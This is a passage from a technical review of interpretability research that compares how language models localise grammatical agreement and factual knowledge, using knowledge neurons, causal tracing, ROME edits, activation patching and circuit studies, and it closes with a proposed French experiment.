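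R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

The result is 1 if every prompt depends on the same neurons in the same proportions, and 0 if the lists are all perpendicular.

Niu and colleagues say that agreement and facts fall within the same range. Their appendix supports this for BERT and LLaMA-2 7B, but not for GPT-2:

| Model | Measure | Determiner-noun agreement | 34 factual relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Neurons at 70% | 1.86 to 9.79 | 0.17 to 28.99 |
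| BERT | R² | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | Neurons at 70% | 0.06 to 1.32 | 1.54 to 42.13 |
| GPT-2 | R² | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Neurons at 70% | 3.38 to 4.93 | 0.04 to 18.10 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | R² | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.80 |

In GPT-2, every agreement dataset scores below every factual relation on both measures and on the final threshold. By these standards, agreement is less localised than facts in the model family that most of the causal tracing work used. The task differs slightly for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. These models process text from left to right, so they can't use a later noun to predict its determiner, and the researchers had them predict the noun instead.

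In BERT, the neurons for both facts and agreement are mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against an older view that syntax is handled in lower layers than meaning. However, their search covers only the position of the blank, where BERT produces its answer. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses number at a masked verb only from about layer 9, after attention has moved it there. Neurons at a masked determiner could hardly use the noun's number any earlier, so one would expect to find them in the top layers.

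Niu and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues place facts in the upper layers, which contradicts Meng and colleagues, who place them in the middle layers. Position may also explain this contradiction, because Meng and colleagues found the middle-layer effect at the end of the subject's name, where Dai and colleagues didn't look.

The search also found neurons for subject-verb agreement in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, it selected the same five neurons for singular verbs whether or not the sentence had a distracting noun, all in the top two layers. Suppressing them lowered the probability of singular verbs and had essentially no effect on plural ones. In LLaMA-2, it selected a single neuron in the last layer for singular verbs, but suppressing it had less effect. Niu and colleagues suggest that each neuron matters less in a larger model.

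One of the LLaMA-2 neurons listed for plural verbs, neuron 5279 in layer 30, is also listed for singular nouns after a determiner and for "himself", so it is unlikely to be a neuron for grammatical number. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the history of interpretability research, a core problem with studying single neurons is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

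### What does causal tracing show for agreement?

Niu and colleagues repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with the same settings. For facts, they again found that, on average, MLPs had an early effect and attention had a late one, along with a weaker late effect of MLPs. For determiner-noun agreement, this division disappeared. For subject-verb agreement, the effects of MLPs were strongest in layers 30 to 35, and those of attention around layer 25.

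They conclude that the division of work between MLPs and attention is less stable than Meng and colleagues had proposed. But the subject-verb result specifically reverses the order found for facts, with the attention effect coming before the MLP effect. This fits the circuit that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma, where the MLPs act after the main attention head. The tracing restores several layers at a time, so the exact peaks are uncertain, but a gap of five to ten layers suggests that the order is real.

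The paper's traces for fact recall and verb choice in GPT-2 XL differ. This is evidence against the shared mechanism the paper suggests, because the traces should look alike if the model did both in the same way.

### Can ROME change a verb?

Niu and colleagues first tested ROME on facts, with two requirements that earlier evaluations had left out. The first is symmetry. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The second is that an edit should carry over to synonyms. If an edit changes Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should call him a linguist. The figures for the two requirements come from a post by Niu and colleagues:

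| Test | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The edit works on the original prompt | 96% to 100% | 100% |
| It carries over to the occupation | 52.35% | 58.36% |
| It works in reverse | 23.71% and 25.17% | 33.40% and 33.64% |

The symmetry test is stricter than it looks because the model must prefer "Canada" to "Italy", even though the edit did not target its association between Italy and Rome. A person could believe that Rome was the capital of both Canada and Italy. The occupation test has a similar problem, because the model may have learned separately that Anaxagoras was a philosopher. Even so, the scores show that ROME changes a particular association and leaves related ones mostly unchanged.

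For grammar, Niu and colleagues give an example instead of a success rate. After "The authors near the taxi drivers", GPT-2 XL normally writes "are". They used ROME to change this to "is". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". They see this as a failure because the edit changed the verb for one subject but did not change the agreement rule.

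The same example is a success by ROME's standards because the edit carried over to a new sentence and did not affect another subject. An edit that made every plural subject take a singular verb would have failed. The example shows that the weights of one MLP can control which verb form follows a particular noun, but not that the model normally stores the noun's number there.

It also leaves open whether ROME made GPT-2 XL treat "authors" as singular or only taught it to write "is" after "The authors". In the first case, the model should also write "The authors has" and "The authors himself", while in the second it would write neither. Testing for these errors would require no new method.

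### Do the shared results point to a shared mechanism?

Niu and colleagues argue that one mechanism may serve both grammar and facts, because the same search finds neurons for each, with similar concentration and in similar layers. They also argue that suppressing these neurons rarely reverses a model's choice, and that edits don't carry over to everything they logically should. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and that researchers need to study attention and whole circuits to understand how a model reaches its answer.

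Someone could accept the first part and reach the opposite conclusion. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists facts, common sense and syntactic concepts together under the hypothesis that MLPs encode knowledge, although it adds that attention heads convey knowledge too. If MLPs store all of these, we would expect to find grammar and facts in the same blocks. Whether to call what they store knowledge is then partly a question of definition. Most of the evidence in the second part concerns how well particular edits work.

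Neither conclusion is secure, because the search for neurons is weak. It scores only MLP neurons, so it cannot show whether an attention head matters more. Its first threshold is relative to the highest-scoring neuron, so at least one neuron would pass even if all the scores were tiny. The researchers then adjust the second threshold until a handful of neurons remain.

Determiner-noun agreement shows how much the search can miss. In "Carl cures ___ horses", BERT makes its prediction at the blank, but the noun is at the next position. Only attention can bring the noun's number to the blank, so BERT needs attention to choose between "that" and "those". Yet the search returns two MLP neurons and no attention heads. These neurons do contribute to the choice, but the search can't show how much of it they account for.

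ROME has the same limitation because it changes only MLP weights. Causal tracing is the only method in the study that compares MLPs with attention, and also the only one that shows a clear difference between facts and subject-verb agreement.

### General-purpose neurons in GPT-2

Another reason one search might find the same neurons for different tasks is that some neurons may regulate the model's predictions in general. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) identified 27 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small that seem to do this. For example, some push towards common words such as "the" and "and", and others suppress unlikely candidates.

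Balogh then applied Dai and colleagues' score to 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt belonged to this group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 ranked in the top 20 on at least 16 prompts. If these neurons stored particular facts, the highest-scoring ones should have differed between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. Balogh concludes that they control how strongly the model expresses information that attention has already supplied.

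Three of the five GPT-2 neurons that Niu and colleagues found for "himself" are among Balogh's eight (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in layer 11), and so is one of their five for singular verbs (number 2173). At least in GPT-2 Small, then, part of the overlap between grammar and facts comes from neurons that affect many kinds of predictions, and that part isn't evidence that the model stores grammar and facts in the same place.

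Balogh's result is limited to one layer of one small model. BERT's knowledge neurons may well be different, since Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between facts with different relations. Removing the top-scoring neurons also raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 points on average, although a positive score should mean that a neuron supports the answer. The score may therefore be unreliable when researchers remove several neurons at once. According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), it is still disputed whether interventions on knowledge neurons localise knowledge at all.

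### Can a small set of neurons affect grammar but not other abilities?

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that damaging certain MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B harms grammar more than other abilities. They selected the neurons by their pre-activations, the values computed before the nonlinear function. In most neurons, these values roughly follow a bell curve. The researchers took the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations departed most from this shape and set their negative values to zero, leaving positive values unchanged.

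The intervention sharply lowered accuracy on BLiMP and on a second grammar benchmark. General damage to the model can't easily explain the drop. As a control, the researchers applied the same intervention to the most ordinary neurons, increasing their number until the model predicted text about as badly as it had after the original intervention. In Llama this took about 40% of the neurons in each layer, but grammar stayed largely intact.

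On eight tests of science, common sense and reading, the pattern reversed for all but TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In Llama, errors rose by about 11 percentage points in the control and by about 4 points after the change to the unusual neurons.

Kong and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that the same MLP neurons support grammar and other abilities equally. MLPs could still be a general store of knowledge, with different neurons storing different kinds. The tests also didn't measure recall of individual facts the way causal tracing does. The neurons had their largest effect on punctuation and on words such as determiners and auxiliaries, so they may support sentence structure more than agreement.

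### Changing grammar through the weights

Kong and colleagues changed activations while the model was running. Permanent changes to the weights usually target something other than grammar. *BiasEdit* (2025), which edits models to reduce stereotypes, notes that researchers now use model editing mainly to change knowledge, meaning facts.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) includes a task called "Past", apparently turning a verb into its past tense, and another on capital cities. Without examples, the unedited model scored 0.0% on "Past" and 1.9% on capitals. With 16 examples in the prompt, it scored 93.8% and 97.0%. The researchers had several recent AI models write weight edits to replace the examples. The edited models scored 90.1% to 96.8% on "Past" and 87.7% to 93.6% on capitals.

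An edit to the weights can therefore bring out a grammatical skill about as reliably as a factual one. But the model could already form the past tense when the prompt contained examples, so the edit seems to select the task without changing the model's knowledge of verbs. Changing a word's grammatical number or the agreement rule would require an edit that does change the model's grammatical knowledge.

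## Can the results for facts and for grammar be compared?

Published results allow only a loose comparison of facts and grammar. The studies use different methods, and the choice of method can make a peak in the middle layers appear or almost disappear. The tasks differ too, since "The keys" already contains the subject's number, but "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't contain the word "Seattle". Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) came closest to a common test in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, where they looked for the circuits behind agreement and factual recall in the same five models. The circuits shared few connections, but every circuit included every MLP.

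### How do the studies differ?

The first three studies in the table are about facts and the other four are about agreement.

| Study | Change to the input | Part patched or removed | Token | Output measure | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Noise on the subject | One layer's state, or ten MLP or attention outputs | All | Difference in probability | GPT-2 XL |
| Geva and colleagues | None | Attention over a few layers | Last | Change in probability | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J |
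| Dai and colleagues | None | Single hidden MLP neurons | The blank | Change in probability | BERT |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Swapped subject | Single output coordinates | Probably the subject | Change in a ratio | GPT-2 and others |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Swapped subject | Whole layers, blocks and single heads | Several, including the last | Logit difference | Gemma 2B |
| Yao and colleagues | Swapped subject | Single heads | Last | Log ratio | Pythia |
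| Arora and colleagues | Swapped subject | Hidden MLP neurons | All | Logit difference | Llama 3.1 8B |

Meng et al. and Finlayson et al. both tested GPT-2 XL, but their results come from interventions of very different sizes. Meng et al. restored ten MLP outputs at one token, which replaces 16,000 numbers, while Finlayson et al. patched one output coordinate, which is a single number.

The two teams also patched in opposite directions. Meng and colleagues restored intact values in a damaged run, while Finlayson and colleagues put changed values into an intact run.

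### Noise or a swapped word?

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether such choices affect the results for facts. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They damaged each prompt in two ways, by adding noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had done, or by swapping in the other prompt's subject. In both cases they restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time.

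The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with a swapped subject. The highest value was two to five times as large with noise as with a swapped subject, depending on how many layers were restored together.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike the model's training data and disrupts its normal processing. They looked for signs of this in GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification, which uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and on ordinary sentences they give "Mary" 58% of their attention. After the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads gave 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to the first "John".

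The researchers then restored the outputs of the heads that normally steer this attention. This brought back all of the model's preference for "Mary" when they had damaged the sentence by swapping names, but only about half of it when they had used noise.

The factual peak may also be weaker with swapping for another reason. After a swap to "The Colosseum", the MLPs outside the restored window still support "Rome", so the restored MLPs have to outweigh a competing answer. Noise leaves no clear competing answer. A weak peak under swapping therefore doesn't prove that MLPs are unimportant for facts.

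Swapping sometimes gives more concentrated results than noise. When GPT-J added or subtracted numbers, the MLP effects were up to four times as concentrated with swapping, while for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible but don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

Most studies of agreement use swapping, which barely produces the mid-layer peak even for facts, so these studies might not reproduce that peak. Niu and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using noise for both tasks, but the general doubts about noise also apply to their comparison.

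### Windows and output measures

Restoring several layers together also makes localisation look stronger. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLPs in GPT-2 XL one at a time and compared the summed effects of neighbouring layers with the effect of restoring those layers together. They used noise and measured probability, as in the original study.

| Layers restored together | Peak compared with the sum of single-layer effects |
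|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times as high |
| 5 | 1.75 times as high |
| 10 | 1.59 times as high |

The peak was weak for single layers. The MLPs in a window may jointly do something that none of them does alone, or restoring them together may stop damaged information from passing through the layers in between. In either case, the result applies to the whole window, so it can't show that a fact is in layer 17. Comparing it with an effect measured at one unit makes facts look more localised than agreement.

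The output measure changes which token seems to matter. For the same MLPs, restored five layers at a time, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Damage to the subject | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When effects were measured using noise and logit differences, the middle of the name had a larger total effect than its end. The importance of the last subject token, one of the main findings about facts, therefore results partly from measuring probability.

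Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has a head that lowers the score of the right name in the "John and Mary" sentences. After a swap, that name had a probability of only 3%, so patching could lower it by at most three percentage points. The head was therefore missed when measuring probability, but found when measuring the logit difference. Gemma 2B has a head that works against the correct verb, and a study that measured only that verb's probability might miss it for the same reason.

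### What if other components compensate?

Removing a component shows how well the model works without it, which can differ from how much the component normally contributes. Suppose that one head adds 2 to the log ratio of the right verb to the wrong one, and a later head responds to its output by subtracting 1. Removing the first head also removes that subtraction, so the log ratio falls by only 1 and the first head appears half as important as it is. A backup head that becomes active only when the main one fails would also make the main head appear less important than it is.

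*Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a study of two-step factual questions, gives this as a reason to replace a head's output with its average instead of zero. Later heads can still compensate when the average is used, though, because they can respond to the missing information. Researchers can measure the compensation directly by repeating the test with all later components held at their original values. The difference between the two results is the amount those components compensated.

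Redundancy affects tests that restore components differently from tests that remove them:

| How two components support the answer | Restoring one in a damaged run | Removing one from an intact run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Large effect | No effect |
| The model needs both | No effect | Large effect |

Causal tracing restores components, so it can show a large effect for each of several interchangeable MLPs. Ablating heads or neurons that are similarly redundant could lead researchers to conclude that no single one matters. If a model stored facts and grammatical number with equal redundancy, using tracing for one and ablation for the other would still suggest a difference.

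The replacement value also matters. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) disabled a random half of the individual values that Mistral 7B's attention heads compute before applying their final matrix. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time.

| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common value | 51.3% |
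| The average | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Values from random or generated text | 17.9% to 27.0% |

Accuracy therefore fell by between 9 and 42 points, although the share of disabled values was always the same. The last row isn't evidence against swapping the subject of a sentence, because swapping takes its values from a nearly identical sentence rather than unrelated text.

### Which methods find the right components?

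*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing localisation methods. One part tests how well a method finds circuits by measuring how far each circuit's behaviour is from the full model's. The circuits range in size from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. A score of 0 is perfect.

On the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 Small, where lower scores are better, random circuits scored 0.75. A fast method that estimates effects from gradients scored 0.03 when it estimated the effect of swapping values and 0.29 when it used averages instead. Swapping has an advantage here because the benchmark also tests the finished circuits by swapping. Ranking whole heads and MLPs instead of the connections between them gave 0.38, even with swapped values.

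The same method can also work well in one model and badly in another. Patching every connection to measure its effect scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where one of the gradient methods scored 0.01 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer examples for patching, which is slower. Patching also tests each connection separately, so it can misjudge what happens when many change at once. Either way, a difference between the results for facts in one model and for grammar in another may come from the search method.

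Later entries to the benchmark did better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped, as did dropping components with unstable contributions. A circuit from a single search may therefore include parts that another search would leave out. The benchmark has no agreement task, so it can't show whether the best methods for its tasks are also best for grammar.

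### Agreement and capitals in the same five models

Hanna and colleagues studied ten tasks in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. Five of the tasks, which they call formal, concern the form of language and include subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns and words such as "ever" that depend on negation. The other five are functional and include recalling a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box.

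Every task used a second prompt, made by swapping words in the first. "Keys" became "key" in the agreement sentences, and "France, whose capital," became "Italy, whose capital,". The connections between attention heads and MLPs were then ranked by estimated indirect effect, and only the fewest needed to preserve at least 85% of the model's preference for the right answer were kept.

The agreement circuits contained an average of 0.71% of the connections in a model. The largest circuits, for a task about the colours of objects, contained 3.00%. The researchers compared circuits by the share of connections they had in common and by how well the circuit for one task performed another:

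| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median performance on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

An overlap of 1 means that the circuits are identical, and a performance of 1 means that a circuit borrowed from another task works as well as the full model. The circuits for recalling a capital from its country and a country from its capital had an overlap of 0.43, so the method can detect similar tasks.

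The circuits for facts and grammar overlap almost as much as the circuits for two grammatical tasks do. These overlap figures are hard to interpret, however, because circuits of different sizes can't overlap fully. The agreement circuit is so much smaller than the circuit for colours that their overlap could be at most about 0.24.

The tasks separate more clearly by circuit performance. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed one group and the two capital tasks formed another. The separation was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single output coordinates. But most formal circuits could barely perform other formal tasks, which is evidence against a single grammar module.

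Every circuit contained all the MLPs, and most of the connections that all tasks shared ran from one MLP to another. Hanna and colleagues call these connections, which spanned all layers, an "MLP backbone". Excluding them at least halved the size of every circuit but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

This supports the idea that agreement depends on MLPs as well as attention, but it doesn't show that MLPs store grammar and facts in the same place. Each MLP counts as one component, although in Llama-3 8B it has thousands of hidden neurons, and a single important connection is enough to include it. Agreement and capitals could therefore use entirely different neurons in every layer. Each layer's attention is divided into 32 heads, so two tasks can more easily use different heads.

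Even in this comparison, Hanna and colleagues measured agreement by a difference in probabilities but knowledge of capital cities by a difference in logits. The choice of measure can affect which components appear important.

### Can researchers isolate grammar from everything else?

Two other studies tried to separate grammatical components from general ones, with mixed results. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences, using 13 phenomena from BLiMP. Removing these features raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than removing random features did, but it often affected grammatical sentences about as much. The paper concludes that this method can't cleanly separate information about violations from general information about the sentence.

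Kong and colleagues had more success with a small share of MLP neurons. Disturbing those neurons harmed grammar most in both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also harmed other abilities more than the control did in Qwen3 8B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Applying a rule and retrieving an item

The tasks would differ even if the protocols matched perfectly. A model can write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by taking the subject's number from the prompt and applying a rule that holds for every noun. Completing "France, whose capital," requires an association that the model learned for France, which no rule would predict.

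Grammar also depends partly on learned facts, such as "keys" being plural. But number has only two values in English, while almost every country has a different capital. The single direction that carries number in Pythia-1B may therefore have more to do with choosing between two options than with grammar.

Results for facts about cities are consistent with this. Part of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests whether a method can change one property of a city in the model's internal vectors, such as its continent, without changing its country or language. About half the tests require the answer to stay the same, so a method that did nothing would score around 50%. The best scores for trained directions were:

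| Property of the city | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85% | 83% |
| Language | 70% | 70% |
| Country | 67% | 64% |

Continent, the property with the fewest possible values, was the easiest to isolate in both models. Continents may be easier for other reasons, such as appearing in texts more predictably. Still, a fair comparison between facts and agreement should use facts with only two possible answers.

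Tasks that a model can't solve from memory are at the other extreme. Hanna and colleagues included one that uses invented nouns: "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" should continue with "trults". A model can't have stored the plural of a word it has never seen. When circuits were grouped by overlap, the circuit for this task was in the same group as the one for subject-verb agreement, as one would expect if both apply a rule. But both tasks also involve grammatical number, which could explain the similarity equally well.

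### Gender and irregular plurals

The closest grammatical counterpart of a fact is an arbitrary property of a single word. In French, "école" (school) is feminine and "hôtel" (hotel) is masculine. Nothing about schools and hotels explains the difference, so a speaker has to learn each noun's gender, much as one learns each country's capital. The speaker then applies a general rule to make the adjective match the noun.

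Many French endings give a clue to a noun's gender, and *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) cites evidence that gender is partly predictable even for nouns that name objects. A careful test would therefore include nouns with misleading endings, such as "eau" (water), which is feminine although most nouns in "-eau" are masculine.

Irregular plurals are a less direct test of retrieval than they seem. If "teeth" is a single token, the model doesn't receive its spelling, so it has to learn that the word is plural just as it does for "keys". The model has to retrieve the irregular form when it produces the word, as in completing "one tooth, two".

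There seems to be no well-known causal study of where a language model retrieves a noun's gender or an irregular plural, although less prominent work may exist. Brinkmann and colleagues changed the gender of words in translations by changing single features, which shows how to control gender but not where the model retrieves it. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* models how a noun's gender and meaning affect the adjectives that people use with it in five languages, but it doesn't examine the inside of a language model.

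### An experiment that would settle the comparison

French makes it possible to separate grammar from retrieval. The article "l'" is the same for both genders, so in "L'école est" the model has to get the gender from what it knows about "école". With an invented noun such as "dapie", the article "le" or "la" gives the gender in the prompt. Questions about continents add a fact with two possible answers:

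| Test | Pair of prompts | Expected answers | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, from the prompt | Le dapie est / La dapie est | grand / grande | The article |
| Grammar, from memory | L'hôtel est / L'école est | grand / grande | The model's weights |
| Fact, from memory | L'Espagne se trouve en / L'Inde se trouve en | Europe / Asie | The model's weights |

The last pair means "Spain is located in" and "India is located in". Researchers would need many such pairs, with the model about equally confident in all three tests. They would run each test in several models and use the same procedure throughout:

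1. Swap the prompts of each pair, without noise, and measure the log ratio of the two answers.
2. Patch the attention output and the MLP output of each layer separately, at the noun or country name and at the last token. Then repeat this with windows of equal size.
3. Patch in both directions, and repeat the tests with later components held fixed to detect compensation.
4. Find the smallest circuit of hidden MLP neurons for each test, and check whether it also works for the other two.

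The number of tokens has to match as well. If the researchers compared one-token nouns with names like "Space Needle", they might mistake how the model combines a name's tokens for a special mechanism for facts. Each test should therefore include both single-token and multi-token words.

If gender from memory depended on the same layers and blocks as continents, but gender from the article did not, the important division would be between retrieving an item and applying a rule. If the two gender tests gave similar results that differed from those for continents, models would process grammar separately even when they have to retrieve it. If all three tests gave similar results, much of the apparent difference between facts and grammar would probably come from the methods researchers have used to study them.
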